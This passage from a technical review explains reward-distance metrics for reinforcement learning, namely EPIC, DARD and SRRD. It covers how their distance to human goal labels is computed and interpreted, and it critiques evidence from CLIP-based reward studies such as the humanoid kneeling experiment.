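C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

This looks like EPIC's canonical form, but S' is now a state that the model predicts after a random action in s, and S'' is a state that it predicts after a random action in s'. The distance is again the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards.

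Shaping still cancels. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward changes the four terms by

- γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γΦ(s')
- −γE[Φ(S')] + Φ(s)
- −γ²E[Φ(S'')] + γE[Φ(S')]

These sum to zero, whatever the transition model predicts.

The last term can still involve impossible steps, as Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge, because S'' follows s' rather than S'. Suppose a robot on a line of numbered squares can stay put or move one square, and the transition being scored goes from square 5 to square 6. Then S' can be 4, 5 or 6 and S'' can be 5, 6 or 7, so the average in the last term includes a jump from 4 to 7. Such a jump is still much closer to the training data than a jump across the whole line.

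They tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent travels to a goal while avoiding balls that move at random. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They compared several rewards with the true one, then trained a policy on each reward and measured its return by the true reward. These are the results under random coverage, averaged over five runs:

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
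|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but noise on impossible steps | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Regression on random pairings | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Preference comparison | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward itself earned 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher.

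The first row checks EPIC on a reward that Wulfe and colleagues built to be a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. Policies trained on it perform well, yet EPIC places it almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated one. Comparing the two regression rows isolates the cause. When the training data included the same random pairings that EPIC uses, the EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls fell from 0.69 to 0.014, while the return hardly changed.

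In Reacher, EPIC also got the order wrong. It placed the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although the policy trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. DARD put them in the right order, but its distances were only slightly different (0.050 for regression and 0.064 for preference), while the returns were far apart (82 and 33).

EPIC's failure in Bouncing Balls was large partly because Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the learned rewards input features that are unreliable on impossible transitions, such as the squared distance between an object's old and new positions. In Reacher, where the network received the raw states and action, the regression reward's EPIC distance was 0.18, compared with 0.69 in Bouncing Balls.

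They also generated 128 random rewards for Reacher by varying the weights on distance to the target, size of movement and reaching the target. Smaller DARD distances generally went with higher returns. In some exceptions, the reward was close to the true one but gave so little guidance that training had not yet found a good policy.

DARD doesn't need a perfect simulator, since most distances barely changed when neural networks trained to predict the next state replaced the more accurate models. The exception was Reacher under expert coverage, where the distance for regression fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The learned model predicted movements that were too large, so it placed the arm's tip away from the target and missed the borderline cases where the rewards disagreed most.

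### What DARD gives up

DARD uses more reliable reward values than EPIC, but it assumes that the environment will keep working the same way. Suppose a robot learns its reward in a building where one door is always locked. A transition model of that building never predicts a step through the door, so DARD leaves the reward for that step out of its averages, while EPIC may include it. The learned reward for that step is a guess, but the robot will act on that guess if someone later unlocks the door, so a large EPIC distance would have been a fair warning. A large distance caused by rewards for teleporting across a room is not a useful warning, because the robot will never teleport.

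The right choice therefore depends on which transitions that are now impossible might become possible. Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD for physical settings where the dynamics are unlikely to change.

Errors in the transition model can also hide differences between rewards. Wulfe and colleagues describe a model of driving that never predicts collisions because they are rare in its training data. Two rewards that differ only on collisions may then appear equivalent, unless the transitions being compared include some collisions. Model errors can't make two rewards that are equivalent everywhere look different, since shaping cancels under any model.

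DARD works badly where all the transitions available from a state earn nearly the same reward. It compares each transition with its neighbours, so when their rewards barely differ, most of what remains is noise in the learned reward. This happens in PointMaze because its time steps are short. Wulfe and colleagues found that a reward learned by regression in PointMaze had a DARD distance of 0.195 under random coverage and 0.480 under expert coverage, while its EPIC distances were 0.015 and 0.034. When they made each time step five times as long, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048.

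Skalse and colleagues raise the more basic objection that DARD's transformation is not itself potential shaping. Shaping adds one term that depends on s' and another that depends on s, whereas DARD's last average depends on both states at once, because S' follows s and S'' follows s'. Two rewards that differ by shaping do get the same transformed version, but nobody has shown that this version ranks policies as the original does. It is also unclear whether rewards that differ by more than shaping could get the same version. Applying the transformation twice may give a different result from applying it once. EPIC's canonical form has none of these problems, because it is the original reward plus shaping and a constant.

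Skalse and colleagues also construct a case where DARD depends on impossible transitions. Three states form a loop, and every action leads to the next state. Two reward functions are zero on all possible transitions and differ only on impossible ones, so neither can affect behaviour, but the DARD distance between them is above zero. This happens only if the transitions being compared include impossible ones. Wulfe and colleagues took theirs from rollouts, which wouldn't include any, so this case is less damaging in practice than the first objection.

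When the reward values are all reliable, DARD has little advantage over EPIC. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of randomly generated rewards in small environments where every reward was fully specified. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for one of their own STARC distances.

### When most transitions are missing

Sometimes researchers have no reward function to query, only a record of the rewards for transitions that occurred. Nyanhongo and colleagues use the term *transition sparsity* for cases where the record covers only a minority of the transitions that could be formed from its states and actions. The dataset may be small, or the environment may make most transitions impossible. For example, a grid of 10 by 10 squares has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than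 400 different moves.

When some rewards are missing from the record, EPIC's estimator adds up the available rewards for leaving a state but still divides by the size of the whole second batch. If that batch has eight entries but the record contains only two of the rewards, 4 and 6, the estimated average is 10/8 = 1.25 instead of something near 5, so the shaping no longer cancels.

Nyanhongo and colleagues measured how missing transitions affect EPIC's estimates. They used eight states and a constant reward of 1 with random shaping added, so the canonical value of any transition should be 0. Over 1,000 simulations, EPIC's estimate of this value for one transition had a standard deviation of 0 when every transition was available, 2.84 when about a third were missing and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

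Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), draws its averages from transitions that follow the pattern of the record. Its canonical form has eight terms:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ is the set of states that follow s', and S₂ is the set of states that follow s, leaving out states where an episode ends. S₃ contains all the starting states in the record, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ contains the states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ contains the states that follow those in S₂.

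The first four terms resemble EPIC's, except that each state is paired with its own successors. Because the successors of s and s' can differ, some shaping is left over:

γ²Φ(S₁) − γ²Φ(S₄) + γΦ(S₃) − γΦ(S₂), on average

The other four terms remove it. For example, γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) contributes −γ²Φ(S₁), which cancels the first leftover, and γ³Φ(S₅), which the final term of the formula cancels. Two of the averages, from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, still require pairs of states that may be missing from the sampled transitions, but some of these pairs will always be present because S₃ includes S₂ and S₄ includes S₁.

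Nyanhongo and colleagues prove worst-case bounds on how much shaping can remain when transitions are missing. If M is the largest absolute potential and Z is the largest absolute unshaped reward, the relative error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/3Z for SRRD. The proof compares two equivalent rewards on the same transitions and assumes that the sample is missing almost none of the transitions that follow its own pattern. The bounds may make SRRD look better than it is, because the relative error is defined by dividing by the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has twice as many terms as the others.

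On 20-by-20 versions of a grid and Bouncing Balls, Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled transitions to estimate the distance between pairs of equivalent rewards, so the correct distance was always 0. SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than DARD, and DARD generally did so with fewer than EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, coverage stayed below 10% however long they sampled, and EPIC did little better than Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

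They then used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of behaviour, by finding the most similar rewards from known agents. The tests covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. With StarCraft II game scores as the reward, accuracy was 76.5% for SRRD, 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. The margins were often smaller for rewards learned from demonstrations. The test also measures how well a distance separates agents, not how well it measures closeness to a true reward.

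Nyanhongo and colleagues tested unbiased estimates of the averages and, separately, regression to predict the missing rewards, but SRRD still performed better. However, SRRD requires more computation. Its number of operations grows with N_V × N_M², as DARD's does in the same implementation, so the batches of 32,768 that Gleave and colleagues used for EPIC would require on the order of 35 trillion operations.

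## How does the distance become a correlation with human labels, and how should the number be read?

Even the quick EPIC estimate for PointMass took 17 million reward queries, far too many for people to answer. Rocamonde and colleagues avoid needing so many by comparing only rewards that depend solely on the state a step reaches. Canonicalisation then has almost no effect, so a modest set of labelled states is enough to estimate the distance.

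### Why canonicalisation drops out

"Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning" gets its learned rewards from CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn images and text into vectors, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The reward for a state is the cosine of the angle between the vector for an image of the state and the vector for a description of the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reference reward is a human label on the same state, 1 for goal and 0 for not goal. Neither reward depends on the action or the previous state, so both have the form R(s'), where s' is the state being scored.

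Canonicalisation needs m(s), the average reward for leaving s. EPIC draws the next state for this average from the same distribution whatever s is, so m(s) is the same everywhere and equals the average reward, R̄. The overall average M is also R̄. Putting these into the canonical form gives

C(R)(s') = R(s') + γR̄ − R̄ − γR̄ = R(s') − R̄

Correlation ignores the constant R̄, which leaves

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

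where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the learned reward and the labels, taken directly over the sampled states. The discount factor has disappeared, and so has the second batch of samples. Impossible transitions are no longer a problem either, because the calculation never pairs a state with a random successor.

The formula also holds when the reward depends only on the state a step leaves. Then m(s) is R(s), so the canonical form is R(s) + γR(s') − R(s) − γR̄, which simplifies to γ(R(s') − R̄). This is the result above multiplied by γ. The formula doesn't hold for a learned reward that depends on both states.

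### The formula for goal labels

With labels of 1 and 0, the correlation has a simple form. Let p be the share of sampled states that are goals, μ₁ the average learned reward on goal states, μ₀ the average on the others, and σ the standard deviation of the learned reward over all sampled states.

The product of reward and label is zero on every non-goal state, so its average is pμ₁. The average reward is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, and the average label is p. The covariance is therefore

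pμ₁ − p[pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀] = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The standard deviation of the labels is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ

Statisticians call this the point-biserial correlation. *smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing between types of correlation, gives the same formula and notes that coding the labels as −1 and 1 would change the formula but not the value of ρ.

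Rocamonde and colleagues describe ρ as a measure of how well CLIP separates goal states from non-goal states. This is fair if "separates" means the gap between the two groups' averages relative to the overall spread. One of their captions equates ρ with the gap itself, which is true only if σ equals √(p(1 − p)).

### A line of five states

Suppose a robot moves along a line of states numbered 0 to 4, and the goal is state 4. A person labels state 4 with a reward of 1 and the other states with 0. The learned reward for each state is its number. Under either reward, the best policy is to move to state 4 and stay there.

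If all five states have equal weight, p is 0.2, the average reward is 4 on the goal and 1.5 elsewhere, and σ is √2. The correlation is 0.4 × 2.5/1.41 = 0.71, and the distance is 0.38.

Anyone repeating this calculation should use the formula in the proof by Rocamonde and colleagues, not the one in the lemma it is meant to prove. The lemma as printed integrates the reward over goal states and over non-goal states without dividing by the share of each, so it has pμ₁ − (1 − p)μ₀ where the proof has μ₁ − μ₀. On the line, the lemma's version gives a correlation of −0.11 instead of 0.71. Adding a constant to every reward would also change its result, which can't happen with a correlation.

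The distance of 0.38 reflects a real difference, because the two rewards can lead to different behaviour in another environment. Suppose the robot at state 3 can either stay there for good or attempt a jump that leaves it permanently at 4 half the time and at 0 otherwise. Staying is better by state number (3 per step against an average of 2), but jumping is better by the goal label (an average of 0.5 against 0). On the ordinary line, however, the same distance corresponds to no loss. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that the quality of the optimal policy for the CLIP reward "depends entirely on the Pearson correlation".

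EPIC normally ignores differences in units, constants and shaping. For rewards that each depend on a single state, it ignores only units and constants, because shaping with a varying potential would make the reward depend on the previous state as well. The state number guides the robot towards the goal much as shaping would, but it isn't shaping, so EPIC counts it as disagreement.

If the learned reward contains shaping, the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, shaping the goal label with a potential equal to the state number, with γ = 0.9, produces a reward whose full EPIC distance from the label is 0. Correlating the shaped reward directly with the label, over all 25 pairs of states with equal weight, gives a correlation of 0.61 and a distance of 0.44. A researcher should therefore check what a reward takes as input before using the shortcut. A reward that scores video clips, for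 example, may depend on several states.

A reward identical to the label has the smallest possible distance, but it gives the robot no guidance until the label arrives. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports a similar problem with a reward for robot arms, which is trained by minimising its EPIC distance to a division of each video into subtasks, such as picking up a table leg and screwing it in. Minimising that distance alone could produce a reward that doesn't reflect progress within a subtask, so the training also penalises rewards that don't rise over an expert demonstration. Without this penalty, robots trained on the reward did significantly worse.

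### The share of goal states

The distance can change a lot when the reward stays the same and only the mix of states changes. Luck (2020), in *Nonoverlap proportion and the representation of point-biserial variation*, writes the correlation in terms of d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within a class:

ρ = d√(p(1 − p)) / √(1 + d²p(1 − p))

Suppose the averages are one apart and the standard deviation within each class is 1, so d = 1. If half the sampled states are goals, the correlation is 0.45 and the distance is 0.53. If 5% are goals, the correlation is 0.21 and the distance is 0.63. These are the distances for some other values:

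| Gap d | 50% goals | 20% goals | 5% goals | 1% goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

If the rewards in each class follow a bell curve, a random goal state earns more than a random non-goal state 98% of the time when the gap is 3, and 76% of the time when it is 1. Yet the better reward has the larger distance, 0.60 measured where 1% of states are goals, compared with 0.53 for the worse reward measured where half are goals. The usual thresholds for a "large" correlation don't help here, because according to *General formulae for transforming Pearson’s r to the scale of Cohen’s d*, they are inaccurate or even misleading when the two groups differ in size.

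Luck endorses a correction that earlier researchers had proposed, which is to calculate the correlation as if the groups were equal:

ρ = d/√(d² + 4)

If the share of goals, p, is known, a reader can estimate what a published distance would be with equal groups. The first step is to convert the correlation ρ to the gap between the groups, d = ρ/√(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ²)). A distance of 0.63 with 5% goals means a correlation of about 0.21 and a gap of about 1, so the distance with equal groups would be about 0.53. *Meaningful Associations Redux* gives the same conversion from d and stresses that it assumes groups of equal size, so the result describes a balanced sample rather than the researcher's own.

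Whether to correct the distance for the share of goal states depends on where that share came from. The share is part of the coverage distribution, and EPIC is supposed to depend on coverage. If goals are rare in the situations the policy will face, a reward that varies a lot among non-goal states could cause trouble there, and the uncorrected distance reflects that. But often the share is a by-product of how someone collected the images. Rocamonde and colleagues pooled images from rollouts of every saved version of a policy from one training run. The goal share in a set like this depends on how early in training the policy learned the task. They chose the run in which their largest model gave the highest reward, so one of the rewards being compared also helped determine the sample.

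Comparing several rewards on a single labelled set avoids most of the problem, since the share of goal states is the same for all of them, but the ranking can still depend on that share. Suppose two rewards each average one point higher among goal states than among the others. Reward A has a standard deviation of 2 among goal states and 0.5 among the others, and reward B has the reverse. With equal groups, both have a distance of 0.58. With 5% goal states, A has a distance of 0.59 and B has 0.67, because B varies more among the non-goal states, which are now nearly all of the set. With 95% goal states, A has 0.67 and B has 0.59.

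### Why a perfect ranking can still be far away

A reward that ranks every goal state above every non-goal state will usually still have a distance well above zero from the labels. Barbiero (2024), in *Maximal point‐polyserial correlation for non‐normal random distributions*, explains that two variables can have a correlation of 1 only if their distributions have the same shape, apart from shift and scale. The distribution of a continuous learned reward can't have the same shape as that of a label with two values.

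Suppose the learned reward follows a single bell curve over the sampled states, and the person labels exactly the top share p as goals. Barbiero gives the correlation as

ρ = φ(ω)/√(p(1 − p))

where ω is the cut-off, in standard deviations from the mean, and φ(ω) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The correlation is highest when the cut-off is the median, where it equals √(2/π), or 0.80. The distance then can't fall below 0.32. With 20% goals the lowest possible distance is 0.39, and with 5% goals it is 0.51, even though the reward never ranks a non-goal state above a goal state. The state number on the line was in this position. Given how its values are spread, no other ordering of them would have brought it closer to the label than 0.38.

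The limit of 0.80 doesn't apply to every reward. Luck notes that when each class has its own bell curve, the correlation can approach 1 as the two curves move apart. A good reward for a task with a clear-cut goal might produce two such clusters, one of high values and one of low values. A researcher can find the limit for any set of rewards by sorting the states by reward from highest to lowest, labelling the top share p as goals, and calculating the correlation between the rewards and these artificial labels.

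Some researchers divide by this limit. *Reconciling shared versus context-specific information in a neural network model* studies how people divide experience into events. It correlates the proportion of people who perceived a boundary at each moment with a model's yes-or-no boundaries. Because the range of possible correlations depends on how many boundaries the model infers, the study rescales each correlation by the largest and smallest achievable values. Applied to goal labels, this rescaling would give the maximum score to any reward that ranks all goals above all non-goals, including the state number.

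The rescaled figure is useful, but it isn't an EPIC distance. It would treat the state number and the goal label as identical, although they differ on the jump from state 3. It also isn't guaranteed to satisfy the triangle inequality. Substituting it without saying so would be a mistake, but printing the limit next to the ordinary distance does no harm.

Part of the distance also comes from the coarseness of the question. The person labelling the robot may well think half-kneeling is better than lying flat, but they can't record that with a yes-or-no answer. For a bell-curved reward cut into equally common categories, numbered in order, Barbiero's formula gives a highest possible correlation of 0.94 with five categories and 0.97 with ten. Adding categories therefore lowers the minimum possible distance, from 0.32 with two to 0.17 with five and 0.13 with ten.

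### Mistakes in the labels

Labelling errors push the distance up further. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives the limit that such errors place on correlation with human scores on a scale. It treats each score as the true quality plus an independent error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. Under this model, a perfect scoring system's correlation with the human scores is at most √reliability.

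If reliability is 0.8, the correlation can reach at most 0.89, and a perfect reward has a distance of 0.23 from the scores. Scores from two equally reliable people on the same items correlate at only 0.8, a distance of 0.32. A learned reward can therefore be closer to each person's scores than those scores are to each other, without being better than human judgement. Averaging the two people's scores halves the error variance and reduces the perfect reward's distance to 0.17.

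Errors in goal labels are slightly different, because they can only change a goal's label from 1 to 0 or a non-goal's label from 0 to 1. Suppose a person mislabels 5% of states at random, and the learned reward equals the correct label on every state. If half the states are goals, the correlation is 0.9 and the distance is 0.22. If only 5% are goals, the correlation falls to 0.67 and the distance rises to 0.41. In that second case, 10,000 states would include 500 goals. The person would correctly mark 475 of them but also mark 475 of the 9,500 non-goals, so half of the marked states would be wrong.

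Errors can also make the distance too small. If the camera hides one of the robot's knees, both the person and CLIP may mistake a crouch for kneeling, and their shared error counts as agreement. A second person looking at the same images wouldn't reveal the error.

In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) left the humanoid robot out of their experiments with CLIP rewards. They thought it couldn't be evaluated with quantitative rigor because success there depends on subjective human labels. That seems too strict for a task like kneeling, where two people could label the same few hundred images and measure how often they disagree.

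### Sampling error and pooling

The labelled states usually come from rollouts, and neighbouring states in a rollout are nearly identical. Suppose a researcher labels 100 rollouts of 100 steps each and finds a correlation of 0.6, which corresponds to a distance of 0.45. The standard approximation, which treats all 10,000 states as independent, gives a 95% interval for the distance of 0.44 to 0.45. If the robot barely moves during each rollout, the sample contains only about 100 independent states, and the interval is closer to 0.38 to 0.52.

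Gleave and colleagues had a similar problem with episode return correlation. They drew whole episodes at random from their data, with replacement, and recalculated the distance for each new sample. The same procedure works for labelled states if the researcher draws whole rollouts instead of single images. Koussios and colleagues report the spread across five training runs, which instead measures how much the learned reward varies from run to run.

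Researchers must also decide whether to pool the states from all rollouts or calculate a distance for each rollout and average the results. Rocamonde and colleagues pool the states. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but averages the distances over trajectories. Its benchmark contains 2,454 trajectories from text-based tasks such as household chores and online shopping, and its reference reward measures progress, rising steadily to 1 along an expert's trajectory.

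The two methods can give very different distances. For example, two rollouts might each have labels 0, 0, 1, 1, while the learned reward is 0, 0, 1, 1 in one and 10, 10, 11, 11 in the other, perhaps because the lighting is different. The correlation within each rollout is 1, so the average distance is 0. When the rollouts are pooled, the correlation is 0.10 and the distance is 0.67.

Averaging is more sensible if the policy can't affect the lighting, because the extra 10 is then the same whatever it does. If the robot can walk from the dark end of the room to the bright end, the extra 10 will attract it there whether or not it performs the task, so the pooled distance is the better warning.

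Pooling has the opposite weakness, because it can give a fairly low distance to a reward that recognises successful rollouts but not the moments of success. Suppose half the rollouts fail completely, the other half spend 80% of their time in the goal state, and the reward is 1 throughout the successful rollouts and 0 throughout the failures. The pooled distance is 0.30, which suggests reasonable agreement, but the reward gives no information about which moments within a rollout are successful.

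Failed trajectories also complicate averaging. Shen and colleagues give every step of a failed trajectory a reference reward of 0, and a correlation with a constant is undefined, so any average that includes such trajectories depends on the value the researcher assigns to them. A reader also can't convert an average distance back into an average correlation. Two trajectories with correlations of 1 and 0 have an average correlation of 0.5 and an average distance of 0.35, while a single trajectory with a correlation of 0.5 has a distance of 0.5.

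### What to report

A reader needs the following to make sense of a distance to human labels:

- Who labelled the states, by what criteria, and how often a second person agreed. Rocamonde and colleagues had one of the authors do the labelling and acknowledge that their protocol "might be biased". They do publish their criteria. For kneeling, both knees had to touch the floor, and the robot could not be losing its balance.
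- Which policies the states came from, how many rollouts there were, and whether the researcher pooled them.
- The share of goal states, with the average and standard deviation of the reward in each class. From these, anyone can work out the distance for a different share, because σ² = ps₁² + (1 − p)s₀² + p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)², where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations on goal and non-goal states.
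- The correlation as well as the distance, with an interval for each. In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, one of the rival methods has distances between 0.70 and 0.71 on all five tasks. Someone new to the scale might take that for partial agreement, but a correlation of about 0 is hard to misread.

For an imaginary study, the report might read: "Two people who did not know which reward we were testing labelled 2,000 states from 100 rollouts of a partly trained policy. They agreed on 96% of the states, and a third person decided the rest. Goal states made up 20% of the sample. Over the pooled states, ρ was 0.52 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62, resampling whole rollouts), which gives a distance of 0.49 (0.44 to 0.54). If the same reward values had been rearranged so that every goal state had a higher reward than every other state, the distance would have been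 0.39."

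## What have studies that used the distance with labels found?

Few studies have measured EPIC distance to human labels. Rocamonde and colleagues did so first, in a study of a humanoid robot. They found that larger CLIP models gave rewards closer to a person's labels, and that the robot learned to kneel only with the closest reward. Later studies also tend to report smaller distances alongside better behaviour, but they mostly use programmed rewards instead of human labels.

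### The humanoid study

The simulated humanoid has a built-in reward for standing up, based on the height of its centre of mass. It has no rewards for kneeling, doing the splits or sitting in the lotus position, and these would be hard to write. Rocamonde and colleagues instead trained each policy on CLIP rewards for 10 million steps.

One author then watched 100 trajectories for each of eight tasks. A trajectory counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of its 100 steps. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits, 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for standing on one leg and crossing the arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the robot's round feet make standing on one leg very hard or impossible. They also think that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing.

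The robot's success rate depended heavily on how the scene looked. With the simulator's default colours and camera, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of trajectories. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera pointing slightly downwards raised it to 100%.

They also labelled single images as kneeling or not kneeling, so that they could measure each reward's EPIC distance to the labels.

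### Four sizes of CLIP

Rocamonde and colleagues made this comparison for four CLIP models of increasing size. The distance to the labels fell nearly linearly with the logarithm of model size. But the policies' human-judged success at kneeling jumped from 0% with each of the three smaller models to 100% with the largest.

The distance can fall smoothly while behaviour changes suddenly. Suppose a robot can lie down, crouch or kneel, and four models give lying a reward of 0 and crouching a reward of 4. They give kneeling 2, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. If the three postures have equal weight, the distances to the kneeling label are 0.71, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.46. The best policy is to crouch under the first three models and to kneel under the fourth. The change is sudden because the optimal policy depends only on which posture has the highest reward, while the distance depends on the rewards for all three.

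Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the point at which a policy starts to succeed is difficult to predict. A researcher who had seen only the distances for the three smaller models could not have known that the next model would work.

### Goal-baseline regularisation

The same study tried to improve the rewards with a second prompt. CLIP's vector for an image reflects everything in the picture, including things irrelevant to the task. *Goal-baseline regularisation* reduces their influence. It draws a line through the vector for a description of the goal, "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the vector for a baseline description, "a humanoid robot".

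The position of an image along this line should show how far the robot has got from merely being a robot to being a kneeling one. Let P be the distance still to go to the goal, measured along the line, and let Q be the distance from the image's vector to the line. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the definition that Rocamonde and colleagues give is equivalent to

regularised reward = 1 − ½[P² + (1 − α)²Q²]

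where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength. With α = 0, this is the ordinary CLIP reward. With α = 1, only the position along the line counts. With α = 0.5, the squared distance from the line counts a quarter as much as usual.

For example, suppose a kneeling image has P = 0.2 and Q = 1.2, and a standing image has P = 0.5 and Q = 1.1. The ordinary reward is 0.26 for kneeling and 0.27 for standing, so the robot earns more by standing. With α = 0.5, the reward is 0.80 for kneeling and 0.72 for standing, so kneeling earns more.

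On the kneeling task, regularisation brought the reward closer to the human labels for all model sizes, and it helped the small models most. Intermediate strengths mostly worked better than either extreme. This makes sense if the line misses some relevant information, because α = 1 would discard that information.

It is unclear whether the smaller distance led to better behaviour. The largest model already produced 100% success at kneeling without regularisation, so the success rate could not rise. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore tried regularisation on the three tasks that had gone badly (hands on hips, crossed arms and standing on one leg). A strength of 0.2 made little difference, and strengths of 0.4 and 0.6 made the behaviour worse. They suggest that regularisation may help small CLIP models more than large ones, or that it improved the rewards too little to matter.

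The distance improved for kneeling but the failures were on other tasks, so they don't show that a smaller distance is useless. A more direct test would be to train a kneeling policy on one of the smaller models with regularisation. If that model's distance matched the largest model's and the policy still failed, the distance would be missing something important.

The study's simpler tasks also leave too little room for improvement. MountainCar, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill, has a programmed reward. Rocamonde and colleagues found that regularised CLIP rewards had the highest correlation with it. But policies reached 100% success at most regularisation strengths once the hill and car had realistic textures.

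### Is the distance a useful proxy?

Rocamonde and colleagues call the distance to human labels "a useful proxy for the reward model quality" and write that it correlates well with how a trained policy performs. Their evidence for this correlation in the humanoid is the kneeling experiment, which supports it less strongly than it appears to.

Three of the four models tied at zero, so the experiment can't show whether the distance ranks them correctly. The one model that worked also had the smallest distance, but this would happen one time in four if distance and success were unrelated.

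Picking the largest model would have predicted the result equally well, without labelling any images. The models also differ in more than size. The smallest is OpenAI's original CLIP, which uses a different type of image network from the other three. Those three come from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, and were trained on a different dataset.

They also did not repeat the comparison on another task. Their post on the forum LessWrong, *VLM-RM Specifying Rewards with Natural Language*, explains that human evaluation was too expensive and that they would expect similar results on other tasks. That's a reasonable guess for poses that CLIP can recognise, but the pose with crossed arms failed even with the largest model.

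The experiment with textures and camera angles could have provided a better test with little extra work. It used one CLIP model and one task, and its three success rates (36%, 91% and 100%) all differ. The human labels could have been reused, since changing the robot's colours doesn't change whether it is kneeling. Calculating the three distances would only have required rendering the labelled states again in each style, but Rocamonde and colleagues report just the success rates.

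The policy results also have weaknesses. They come from only two training runs per model, and the training settings had been tuned in early experiments on kneeling. If those experiments used the largest model, the settings may have suited it better than the others.

The researchers labelled the images and rated success by the same written criteria. If they were too generous about what counts as kneeling, the distance and the success rate could agree without either being accurate. On the project's website, *VLM-RM*, they call the labels the "ground truth reward function", which overstates how reliable the labels are.

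The choice of images could bias the comparison in either direction. The kneeling images came from a training run with the largest model, so they show the kind of kneeling that this model rewards, which favours it. But if a smaller model gives its highest reward to some odd crouch, a policy trained on that model would learn to crouch that way. The labelled set may contain almost no images of that crouch, so the smaller model would look better than it is. Including images from policies trained on each of the four models would reduce both biases.

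There is also some doubt about which images these were. Rocamonde and colleagues write in one appendix that the humanoid states came from a pre-trained expert policy, but in the next they describe a mixture of early and late versions. The second description is probably the accurate one, because it is more detailed and the first refers readers to it.

The difference matters when comparing the distances with another study's, because an expert would probably kneel in a larger share of its images, and that share affects the distance.

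So the study makes the proxy plausible for kneeling but doesn't validate it. Evidence from programmed references gives the proxy no more support. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no relation between a reward's distance and the benchmark score of the resulting policy, with rank correlations of −0.08 and 0.08 on two sets of tasks.

### Subtasks marked by people

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, whose method is called REDS, also used human labels as the reference in part of the study. In one of its tasks, One Leg from the FurnitureBench benchmark, a real robot arm attaches a leg to a table top.

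Human annotators had divided 300 expert demonstrations of this task into subtasks. The reference reward at each moment of a video is the number of the subtask under way. These numbers give more information than goal labels because they distinguish a robot screwing in the leg from one still reaching for it. Using them as rewards also makes every subtask count as an equal step forward, although the annotators never said the steps were equal. For simulated tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World, the benchmark's code marked the subtasks, so no human labels were involved.

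The REDS reward is a neural network that takes in the last few video frames and works out which subtask the robot is on. The REDS team compared it with three other learned rewards. VIPER rewards a robot for behaviour that a video-prediction model finds likely. ORIL learns to tell expert demonstrations from other behaviour, and Rank2Reward does the same while also learning the order of video frames. These are the distances on data that REDS hadn't seen in training:

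| Task | Reference reward | REDS | VIPER | Rank2Reward | ORIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Leg | Human subtask labels | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Door Open | Programmed | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Push | Programmed | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Peg Insert Side | Programmed | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Sweep Into | Programmed | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

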